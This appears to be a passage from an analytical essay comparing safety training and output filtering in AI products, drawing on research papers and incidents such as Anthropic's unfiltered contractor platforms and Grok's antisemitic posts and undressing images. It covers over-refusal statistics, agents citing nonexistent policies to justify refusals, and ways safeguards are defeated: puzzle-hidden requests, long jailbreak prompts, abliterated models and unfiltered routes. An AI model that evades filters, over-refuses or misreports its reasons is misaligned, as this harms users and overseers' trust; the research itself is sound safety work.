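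d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused).

Here z converts a share into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A product that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. If it refused both kinds equally often, its d′ would be zero. A second number, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the two z values, and it falls as the product refuses more requests of either kind.

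The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, each in vague and more explicit versions. Prompts that stressed refusal gave a criterion of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for those that stressed answering, and the criterion was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Differences in d′ were small and inconsistent. More explicit prompts also made the models more willing to refuse, without reliably improving d′.

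For a model with the average d′ of about 2.4, switching from an "answer" prompt to a "refuse" prompt would raise refusals of harmful requests from roughly 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

These figures cover only explicit refusals. The study counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse a harmful request, although no harm resulted. The main judge was a small, old Llama model that was given only the answers, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on just 72 of 105 responses. For the three leading commercial models, the d′ estimates are based on 30 or fewer requests each.

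*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows a similar tradeoff from adding a prompt designed to produce psychologically informed refusals. On XSTest, the prompt raised the model's refusals from 59.0% to 78.5% of the 200 unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% of the 250 safe ones. The model's d′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, which could be due to chance, while its criterion fell from 0.44 to −0.04.

By the same calculation, the input filter in the Jev study raised d′ from about 1.6 to 3.2, so the product became much better at separating harmful from harmless prompts. SAFESHIELD had a d′ of about 2.4, compared with 2.7 for Qwen alone. This difference is within the noise, but there is no sign that SAFESHIELD separated the prompts better than Qwen did alone. On those 400 prompts, it mostly made the product stricter.

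*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models that handle images, without a safety prompt and with two versions of a safety prompt. The prompts produced limited and inconsistent gains in refusing harmful requests, and one model refused up to 43.7% of questions about harmless images. Refusals changed less when the models were asked to locate something in the image.

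Safety language can also lead agents, which are models that use tools such as databases, to give false explanations. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) found that adding this language to the system prompt made all four tested models more likely to justify a refusal with a policy that didn't exist. For example, an agent that failed to fetch a medical record might blame a privacy rule. Only 15 such cases occurred, nine of them involving medical records, but they show why testers shouldn't treat every refusal as evidence that a safeguard worked.

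A system prompt may work better when it addresses known faults, as the claude.ai prompt did with Fable's handling of self-harm. The 72 prompts in the larger study were general, and a few sentences about refusing unsafe requests gave the models little new information about which requests were unsafe.

### Rewriting the request

Image products have rewritten users' requests for years. In OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023, ChatGPT rewrote each request before sending it to the image model. It usually added detail, and it could also leave out a public figure's name or describe a branded object in general terms. OpenAI's more recent ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a "thinking mode" that can expand a basic request and bring in information from the web.

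Suppose a teacher asks for a picture of a surgeon making the first cut, for a biology lesson. If a rewriter removes references to blood and blades from her request, the picture may show a surgeon standing beside a patient. The rewriting removes some harm if the original request would have led to a gory picture, but it also changes what she asked for without notifying her. If the rewriter adds a modern operating theatre to a request about the 1840s, it also introduces an error.

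The standard rates miss these problems. The over-refusal rate doesn't change because the product answered, and the harmful-response rate looks good because the picture is harmless. A fair test needs another measure, such as whether people who see only the original request think the picture fulfils it. Testers should also send harmless requests through the rewriter, since most users never ask for anything else.

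Experiments on open image models suggest that changing the request can work. These systems alter the words, or the numbers that represent them, and leave the weights alone:

- *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes two methods, one that changes risky words and one that adds a safe ending to the prompt. Both reduced sexual and other unsafe content while largely keeping the user's intent.
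- *SafeGuider* (2025) steers unsafe requests towards safe pictures instead of returning a black image. It removed harmful content in about 93% to 96% of tests on non-sexual themes.
- *PromptSafe* (2025) adds a learned signal to the prompt. Only 1.99% of the pictures in its sexual-content test were unsafe, and on harmless prompts it preserved details such as the number of cranes in a picture.

All three results come from the systems' own developers. They are also limited evidence about a commercial product in which a large language model rewrites every request and several filters run afterwards.

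OpenAI's published results are more relevant to such products, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that followed DALL·E 3. On prompts from outside testers, blocking prompts and finished images kept 95.5% of results within policy and avoided over-refusal in 94.1% of cases. When the chat model could also refuse, the figures were 97.1% and 85.6%. On these difficult prompts, the chat model's refusals therefore reduced unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points but increased over-refusal by 8.5 points.

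For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 77.0% of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures produced safe pictures instead. The safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. The safe results could be due to rewriting, the image model's training or prompts that were never likely to work. To measure the effect of rewriting, OpenAI would have to run the same prompts with rewriting switched off, then repeat the test with harmless prompts.

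There is even less controlled evidence on rewriting in text chatbots. It would be especially useful for medical and legal questions, where a small change in wording can make a correct answer wrong for the person who asked.

### A theoretical limit on filters

All these experiments test particular filters against particular prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, no efficient filter can be guaranteed to work for every model.

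The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many computers working at once. One type requires the solver to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring the number r a total of t times and keeping the remainder after division by n. Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another.

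In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has enough computing time to recover the puzzle, solve it and obey the request. A filter that uses much less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The filter could block the attack only by blocking innocent prompts as well, which the theorem rules out because a filter that rejects everything would be useless.

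Ball and colleagues prove related results for output filters and rewriting. The result for output filters applies even to some filters with more computing time than the model, but it assumes that harm is itself very hard to recognise. The rewriting result covers filters that are allowed to make only limited changes to a prompt, and it assumes a kind of hidden watermark that survives those changes.

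The theorem shows that filtering fails for some model, but the researchers had to construct that model and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. An ordinary chatbot has no built-in procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles. The result therefore gives no estimate of how often real attacks get past a filter, and it is even less informative about ordinary harmful requests. A filter could stop 99% of both and the theorem would still hold.

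Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. Their result is a good reason to doubt any company that claims its filter is guaranteed to be safe, particularly if the filter uses much less compute than the model and the model is untrusted.

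The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal state while the model runs, but Anthropic's probes do have that access. In the constructed example, the model has to unlock the harmful request before obeying it. A probe might detect the request at that point, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it would.

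## Experiments on training, and how it compares with filtering

A developer can test the effect of a change in training by training two copies of a model that differ only in that change and sending both the same requests. This is expensive because each copy needs its own training run. OpenAI published one such comparison in August 2025, along with a less controlled comparison of two models it had already released. The new training looks considerably better in the less controlled comparison.

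### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same details.

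Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training favours the ones that score well, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help. On a risky request, the model gets the most reward by giving general information without operational details, or by declining with an explanation and a safer alternative.

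The two copies in the matched pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one copy's safety training rewarded refusals and the other's rewarded safe completions. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in architecture, data and general ability.

OpenAI tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. An automatic grader classified the intent of each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (unclear in purpose). Outside reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

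| | Matched pair: refusals → safe completions | Production pair: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on benign prompts | About the same | Higher |
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Higher | Higher by 9 points |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | Higher by 10 points |
| Answers that reviewers rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Reviewers' average safety rating (0–3) | Higher by 0.06 | Higher by 0.13 |
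| How often reviewers found each model more helpful | 30% and 53% | 32% and 56% |

The production pair shows a ten-point gain on malicious prompts, but the matched pair shows no such gain, so the production pair alone is not enough to credit safe completions with the improvement. GPT-5's other improvements may account for it, or a stronger model may learn the method better, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. OpenAI would have to train a copy of GPT-5 with refusals instead to find out which explanation is right. The benefit on dual-use prompts and the gain in helpfulness are better supported because they appear in both pairs.

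The reviewers' ratings are a useful check on the automatic safety grades. OpenAI's safety policy shaped both those grades and the training reward, so a model could have learned to satisfy the grader without becoming safer. The reviewers never saw the policy but still rated the safe-completion copy slightly safer.

The largest gain in the matched pair was in helpfulness on malicious prompts, which rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. The scale covers only answers already graded safe. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model can gain a point or two by offering advice or alternatives instead of bare refusals, without assisting with the malicious request.

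A harmful-response rate also wouldn't show a change in how severe the failures were. In both pairs, the unsafe answers from the safe-completion model tended to be less severe. On 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, but this pair was uncontrolled. The matched copies were equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion copy was about half a point more helpful. None of these tests included an attacker who could revise a request after a refusal.

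### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Safe-completion training changes what a model will write but doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using ordinary text for one and text with most of the material related to biological threats removed for the others.

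The team used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, they used a small classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents during the last stage of training. The screening used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and every model trained on the same total amount of text.

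The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the standard version by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version, data removal brought scores down to the level of guessing, with no apparent loss of general ability.

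They compared data removal with circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Test | Data removal | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Little knowledge | Little knowledge |
| Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Up to 10,000 steps of training on biothreat-related text | Mostly holds | Fails much sooner |
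| Prompt includes a passage with the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Biothreat training and a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails |

The weakness in the second row affects ordinary businesses as well as attackers, because a company that adapts an open model to its own documents could remove circuit breaking by accident. The weakness in the fourth row is a problem for any product with web search, because a search tool can supply facts that the model never learned. Combining the two methods covered both weaknesses, but no model withstood the attack in the last row.

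The longest retraining attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. That is far more than most earlier studies tried, but a well-funded group could do much more. The models were also small, and the team stopped enlarging the training runs once the ordinary model answered half the questions correctly. The experiment doesn't show how completely data removal would work on a leading model, which can infer a good deal from related material.

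### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws grew as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related data from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then ran an internal test on the released model and on a version trained with that data. The test gives a model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack.

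*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. It also reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% and that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 correct. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed. Even if those two were the only tasks on which the released model and the other version differed, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. With 42 tasks, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.125. The drop may be real, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

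The effect may also be small because Moonshot intervened late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. Facts about pathogens are easier to separate from the rest of biology than exploit writing is from the rest of programming.

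The released model remained very capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On three of them it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest range. These results are compatible with Moonshot's modest goal of not pushing the overall frontier of hacking ability with an open model.

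Moonshot's 81% is a capability score, not a harmful-response rate. It measures how often the model succeeds when it tries. The number of working attacks that users obtain also depends on how often it agrees to try:

harmful successes = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose 100 criminals each ask for an exploit. A model that always tries and succeeds 81% of the time produces 81 working exploits. A model that refuses 95 of the requests and succeeds on 90.5% of the rest produces four or five. The second model has the higher capability score but does much less harm, at least until someone removes its refusals. Conversely, a model without biological knowledge might answer every dangerous question with nonsense, and a judge that only checked for refusals would rate it the most harmful model in the test.

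### Training a model for its filter

Most developers train the model and build the filter separately. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this can make the two work badly together. If training only teaches a model to avoid triggering its output filter, the model may learn to write answers that fall just below the blocking threshold. Filters make most of their mistakes there, on both harmful and harmless answers.

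Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that are far from the threshold. If u is a usefulness score and t is the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, the reward is

R = u + |t − 0.5|.

An answer that the filter scores at 0.5 gets no bonus, while scores of 0.02 and 0.98 both get a bonus of 0.48. This rewards even plainly unsafe drafts, but the filter will almost certainly block them before they reach the user.

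The researchers trained four small open models this way and tested them behind the same filter, Llama Guard 2. They also trained copies with the usefulness score alone, to isolate the effect of the boundary term. The table shows the average harmfulness of what reached the user, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | No extra training | Usefulness reward only | Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
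| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Compared with no extra training, Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models, and average helpfulness stayed level or rose slightly. On the three Qwen models, however, training for usefulness alone (middle column) did about as well as Boundary Guidance. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the boundary term, and even that difference needs to be replicated because each result comes from a single training run.

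Some losses don't show up in the averages. On openly harmful prompts, the three larger models became less helpful as well as less harmful. That may be acceptable, but it could mean they offered fewer safe alternatives. When the researchers dropped the usefulness score and used only the boundary term, the smallest model began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 out of 4. Weak filters also reduced helpfulness. With one called ShieldGemma, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

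One variant rewarded more explicit harmful answers whenever the request looked unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them. The filter missed enough of them to raise harm in three of the four models.

Ball and Haupt tested the models only behind a filter, and they do not address what would happen behind a different one. This is a serious gap for a company that sells several products built on the same weights. A model that has learned to write either clearly safe or clearly unsafe answers could be a good choice for an app with the right filter but a poor one for an API without it.

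### A theoretical limit on training

Whatever the method, training usually makes a bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that this leaves an opening for attackers. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

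Here P₋ is the bad source, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of the bad source than of the good one makes the bad source a better explanation of the conversation so far, so the model gives it more weight in what comes next.

The proof assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Each sentence from the bad source then raises the log odds in its favour by more than some amount β, on average. An attacker needs at most about ln(1/α) ÷ β sentences to reach even odds. If α is one in a million and β is 1, that is about 14 sentences. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, reducing α to one in a billion, it is about 21, only seven more.

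The same framework covers system prompts. Under an additional assumption, a fixed safety instruction also gives only finite protection, because a long enough prompt can outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues built prompts of this kind for Llama models and found that the models' output drifted towards the bad source.

How much this matters for a product depends on whether the theorem's assumptions hold. Real models may not divide neatly into two sources, and a product can limit the length of a conversation. The theorem doesn't cover behaviour that training removes completely, nor does it cover a separate filter. An input filter might well recognise the prompt used in the proof, because that prompt consists of text typical of the bad behaviour. Filters also have a theoretical limit, but neither theorem gives a failure rate, so they can't show which kind of safeguard fails more often in practice.

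### What a fair comparison would require

A fair experiment would begin with one snapshot of the model that has neither safeguard. One team would train a safer copy and another would build a filter around the original, both working from the same list of harms. The experimenters would then test the model with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. The tests without the filter would show how the model behaves when someone has direct access to the weights.

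The two safeguards also need equal over-refusal rates. Developers can adjust a filter's threshold, and they can similarly adjust the share of attack examples in training data. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) describes training models on mixtures with 11%, 15% and 16% attack examples. Larger shares made the models more robust but also made them refuse more harmless requests. The experimenters could adjust both safeguards until each refused, say, 2% of the same harmless requests before comparing harm.

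Fixed prompts would test ordinary misuse. A separate test should give attackers the same time and money against each configuration and have them develop new attacks for each one. Otherwise, attacks developed against the trained model would make the filter look stronger than it is, and vice versa. Some of the harms tested should be absent from the list that the two teams worked from, to show how well each safeguard works on subjects nobody planned for.

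No published experiment described here meets all these conditions. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* includes safety training, training on attack examples and several classifiers, and found limitations in existing methods of both training and filtering. But its examples of standard safety training are finished commercial models, which differ from the other models in much more than their safety training.

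Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers come closer to comparing training with filtering, and the filters stopped far more attacks than refusal training did. But the attackers had disguised their requests, so refusal training could stop few of them. The filters used in the red-teaming contest also blocked far more ordinary requests than refusal training did.

### The case for filtering

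The evidence for filtering is strongest when the goal is to prevent a few severe harms in a product whose weights stay on the company's servers. Later versions of Anthropic's filters kept successful attacks rare while refusing well under 1% of real traffic. No training experiment described here shows a comparable result against determined attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score barely changed after Moonshot removed the relevant data.

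Filters are also much quicker to repair. A company can replace a filter within days of learning about a new attack, and customers don't have to switch to a new model. To fix a fault in the pretraining data, the company may have to train the model again from the beginning. Mistakes in a filter are also easier to reverse. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within two months of launch, but exempting a biologist from a filter can't restore knowledge that the model never acquired.

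O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way around that last problem. A company could remove dual-use knowledge from the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. The model's ability to use facts supplied in a prompt, which attackers can exploit, would then help trusted users, but the arrangement depends on access controls in the wrapper.

### The case for training

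Filters cover only the subjects their developers choose, which is why Fable 5's extra filters made no measurable difference on Anthropic's general safety tests. Training can affect every answer, including the tone of a conversation about self-harm. It can also teach a model to give a partial answer to a dual-use question, where a simple filter has to pass or block the whole answer. The matched pair in OpenAI's experiment shows that this flexibility can make a model both safer and more useful on such questions.

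Training affects every product built on the weights, so its advantage is greatest when a company publishes the weights and anyone can run the model without the wrapper. *Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that a safeguard can still work under those conditions.

Refusals are much easier to undo than gaps in a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, and often fewer, can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant training. People also circulate "abliterated" models, which are open models with their refusals removed. The journal CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that a pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark found almost no guardrails in these models. An open model with excellent refusals may therefore be safe in its developer's app but unsafe in a modified copy a week later.

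Removing data from a model's training set has a longer-lasting effect but prevents fewer kinds of harm. It can keep a model from knowing how to handle a pathogen, but it can't stop a model from flattering a user who is losing touch with reality, because that harm requires no special knowledge.

### Failures that both layers share

Combining training with a filter helps only if the filter catches what the trained model gets wrong. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a particularly poor case, in which Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, flagged only five of 105 harmful requests that the model had answered. If the filter caught the same share generally, adding it to a model that answers 2% of harmful requests would reduce that figure only to 1.9%.

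Retraining the filter on examples aimed at this weakness greatly improved detection. One version caught about 90% of the same 105 requests, and its average detection rate on 24 other benchmarks rose from 30% to 48%. But its false alarms on XSTest's safe questions rose from 1.6% to 13.3%. Another version caught 99% of the 105 requests but wrongly flagged 38% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.5% before retraining. The requests that a model wrongly answers probably resemble harmless ones, which is partly why the model answers them, so a filter that catches them will tend to flag harmless requests too.

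Training can also produce answers that a filter is bad at judging. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines how some filters treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that the whole answer is safe. Answers that refuse and then help anyway make up at most 0.26% of answers to harmful prompts in the labelled data the study describes, so a filter may have little chance to learn about them. Safe-completion training encourages answers that decline part of a request and help with the rest. If the help goes too far, the refusal at the beginning could lead the filter to judge the whole answer safe. Fable 5.1 made this kind of mistake when it declined questions about illegal drugs and then added practical details.

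## Incidents in which the safeguards changed and the model did not

Companies have accidentally left filters off or changed a chatbot's instructions, apparently without changing the model. These incidents are natural experiments because they change one layer of a product, much as a tester would, though nobody planned them as research. They are much harder to interpret than a test because they usually lack a comparable group of users and a full record of requests.

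### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the largest such event. Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

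The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic released several models during those months, so more than one model ran with its filters off.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the messages people had sent during the period. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

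### Why the review doesn't measure the filters' value

It would be easy to conclude that the filters had never been needed. But the harm a filter prevents depends on how many people try to do harm:

harm prevented = harmful attempts × (share that succeed without the filter − share that succeed with it).

If none of the contractors was trying to build a weapon, even a perfect filter would have prevented nothing there. The public products have a different mix of users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

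Finding no cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the contractors were just like the public and the review would have caught every serious attempt, finding none among 50,000 people would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 17,000. In a product with 100 million users, that would be about 6,000 people.

The review could also have missed cases, because reading flagged transcripts can reveal Sonnet's false alarms but not the conversations it wrongly passed. Sonnet checked only what people wrote, so, like an input filter, it could not detect problems that appeared only in the model's replies.

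The red-teaming transcripts are a particular problem because a malicious red-teamer's conversations would have looked like everyone else's. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, and about 35 of the 378 were real misuse, there was still a 1 in 20 chance that the sample contained none of them.

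Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasons that serious help with a weapon takes repeated use over weeks, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. But a person can spread a project over many short conversations, and the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so some certainly used the models often enough to get that kind of help. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some dangerous projects can be detected only by looking across many requests. A review that flags transcripts one at a time could miss such a project.

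In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) also rejects the premise, arguing that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The contractor data can't settle this, because it depends on what a would-be attacker lacks. Anthropic's conclusion still seems reasonable for this group, most of whom were presumably there to get paid, but it would be a poor argument for switching the filters off in a public app.

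A better comparison would follow the same contractors after the filters came on in April 2026. Counting the blocked requests and checking a sample by hand would give some idea of how often this group asks for dangerous help. It would also show how much legitimate work the filters interrupt, which the review of the gap couldn't measure.

The incident is much better evidence about Anthropic's controls than about its filters. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. The gap was still open at the time, and the assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised the February rating from very low to low, and it says the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

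In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The contractor gap removed a safeguard but produced no clear harm. In July 2025, a change to the wrapper of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently caused obvious harm within hours. Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler".

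xAI blamed an update that it made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of them led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains. xAI insisted that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

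If that is right, the incident is close to an ideal natural experiment, with the same weights, different instructions, and a sudden start and end. But outsiders have only xAI's word that the weights stayed the same. Before xAI gave its account, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that the company had quietly begun using Grok 4, which Musk planned to introduce that week. Ringer thought a proper fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

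xAI's first public statement didn't clearly favour either explanation. It said the company had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it, but it also talked about updating the model, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe a badly trained model or a badly instructed one.

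The timing doesn't settle the question, because a company can withdraw a bad instruction or switch back to an older snapshot within minutes. xAI's account is more specific, and Ringer was speculating from outside the company, so the old instructions are probably the better explanation. But xAI had an obvious interest in not blaming a model in the week it was launching a new one.

To fix Grok, xAI paused its replies, deleted posts, removed the old code and published a new system prompt. The company had also said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. Because xAI made these changes close together, Grok's return to normal can't show which of them mattered.

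Even if the old instructions set off Grok's antisemitic posts, the model also mattered, because it followed an instruction about tone as far as antisemitism. A model with firmer training might have stopped earlier. xAI could separate the two effects with a small factorial test, replaying the same posts to two models, each with the old and the new instructions.

An earlier Grok incident is even harder to interpret. The chatbot inserted false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into answers on various topics. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot, but it did not say what the employee changed. Grok told users that its system prompt contained an instruction to accept the claims, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is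 weak evidence.

### Grok's image tools in January 2026

At the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok to edit photos of real people to make them appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok created about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* (2026). That is an average of more than 11,000 images an hour. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that, at the peak, users were using Grok's public replies to undress people thousands of times an hour.

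These figures show an enormous amount of harm, but they aren't harmful-response rates, because they don't include the requests that Grok refused. A product with ten times as many users could produce more such images than Grok even if it refused a larger share of requests.

X restricted the tools in stages, and the restrictions depended on how a person reached Grok.

| Route to Grok | Around 9 January | After X's announcement on 14 January |
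|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Image tools for paying subscribers only | X said it had blocked edits of real people into revealing clothing for everyone |
| Grok elsewhere on X | Image editing still open to free users | X said it would block images of real people in underwear or similar clothing where they are illegal |
| Separate Grok app and website | Still free to use | Tests still produced "undressing" images |

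The table combines several reports. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the subscription rule and the app that remained free. TechSpot (2026) found that the rule covered only public replies, so free users could still edit images through X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in its app. After the wider announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the new block wasn't yet working on X. *WIRED*'s *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reported that the separate app and website still produced sexualized images.

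The subscription rule can reduce harm to victims without making the model's answers any safer. Suppose free users send 900 of every 1,000 abusive requests, and Grok fulfils 80% of abusive requests, whoever sends them. Charging for the tool would cut the number of abusive images from 800 to 80 if no free user subscribed. The harmful-response rate would still be 80%, so Grok would be as likely as before to fulfil a paying user's abusive request.

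Comparing X with the separate app may not accurately measure the effect of the later block, which only X had. The reports don't establish that both products used the same snapshot of the image model. People could also move from one to the other. If the block led the most determined users on X to switch to the app, abuse would decrease on X and increase in the app, and the gap between them would exaggerate how much abuse the block prevented.

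### Faults outside the tested product

A normal safety test covers the configuration the tester chose. The contractor gap and the Grok image tools show how much can depend on the routes nobody chose. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of harmful requests on a product's main route, while the unfiltered model answers 20% on a forgotten one. If the forgotten route carries 1% of the harmful requests, the overall rate is

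0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%.

The fault becomes more serious once attackers learn about the route. If they send half their requests through it, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed. Testing the main route would still give a rate of 1%.

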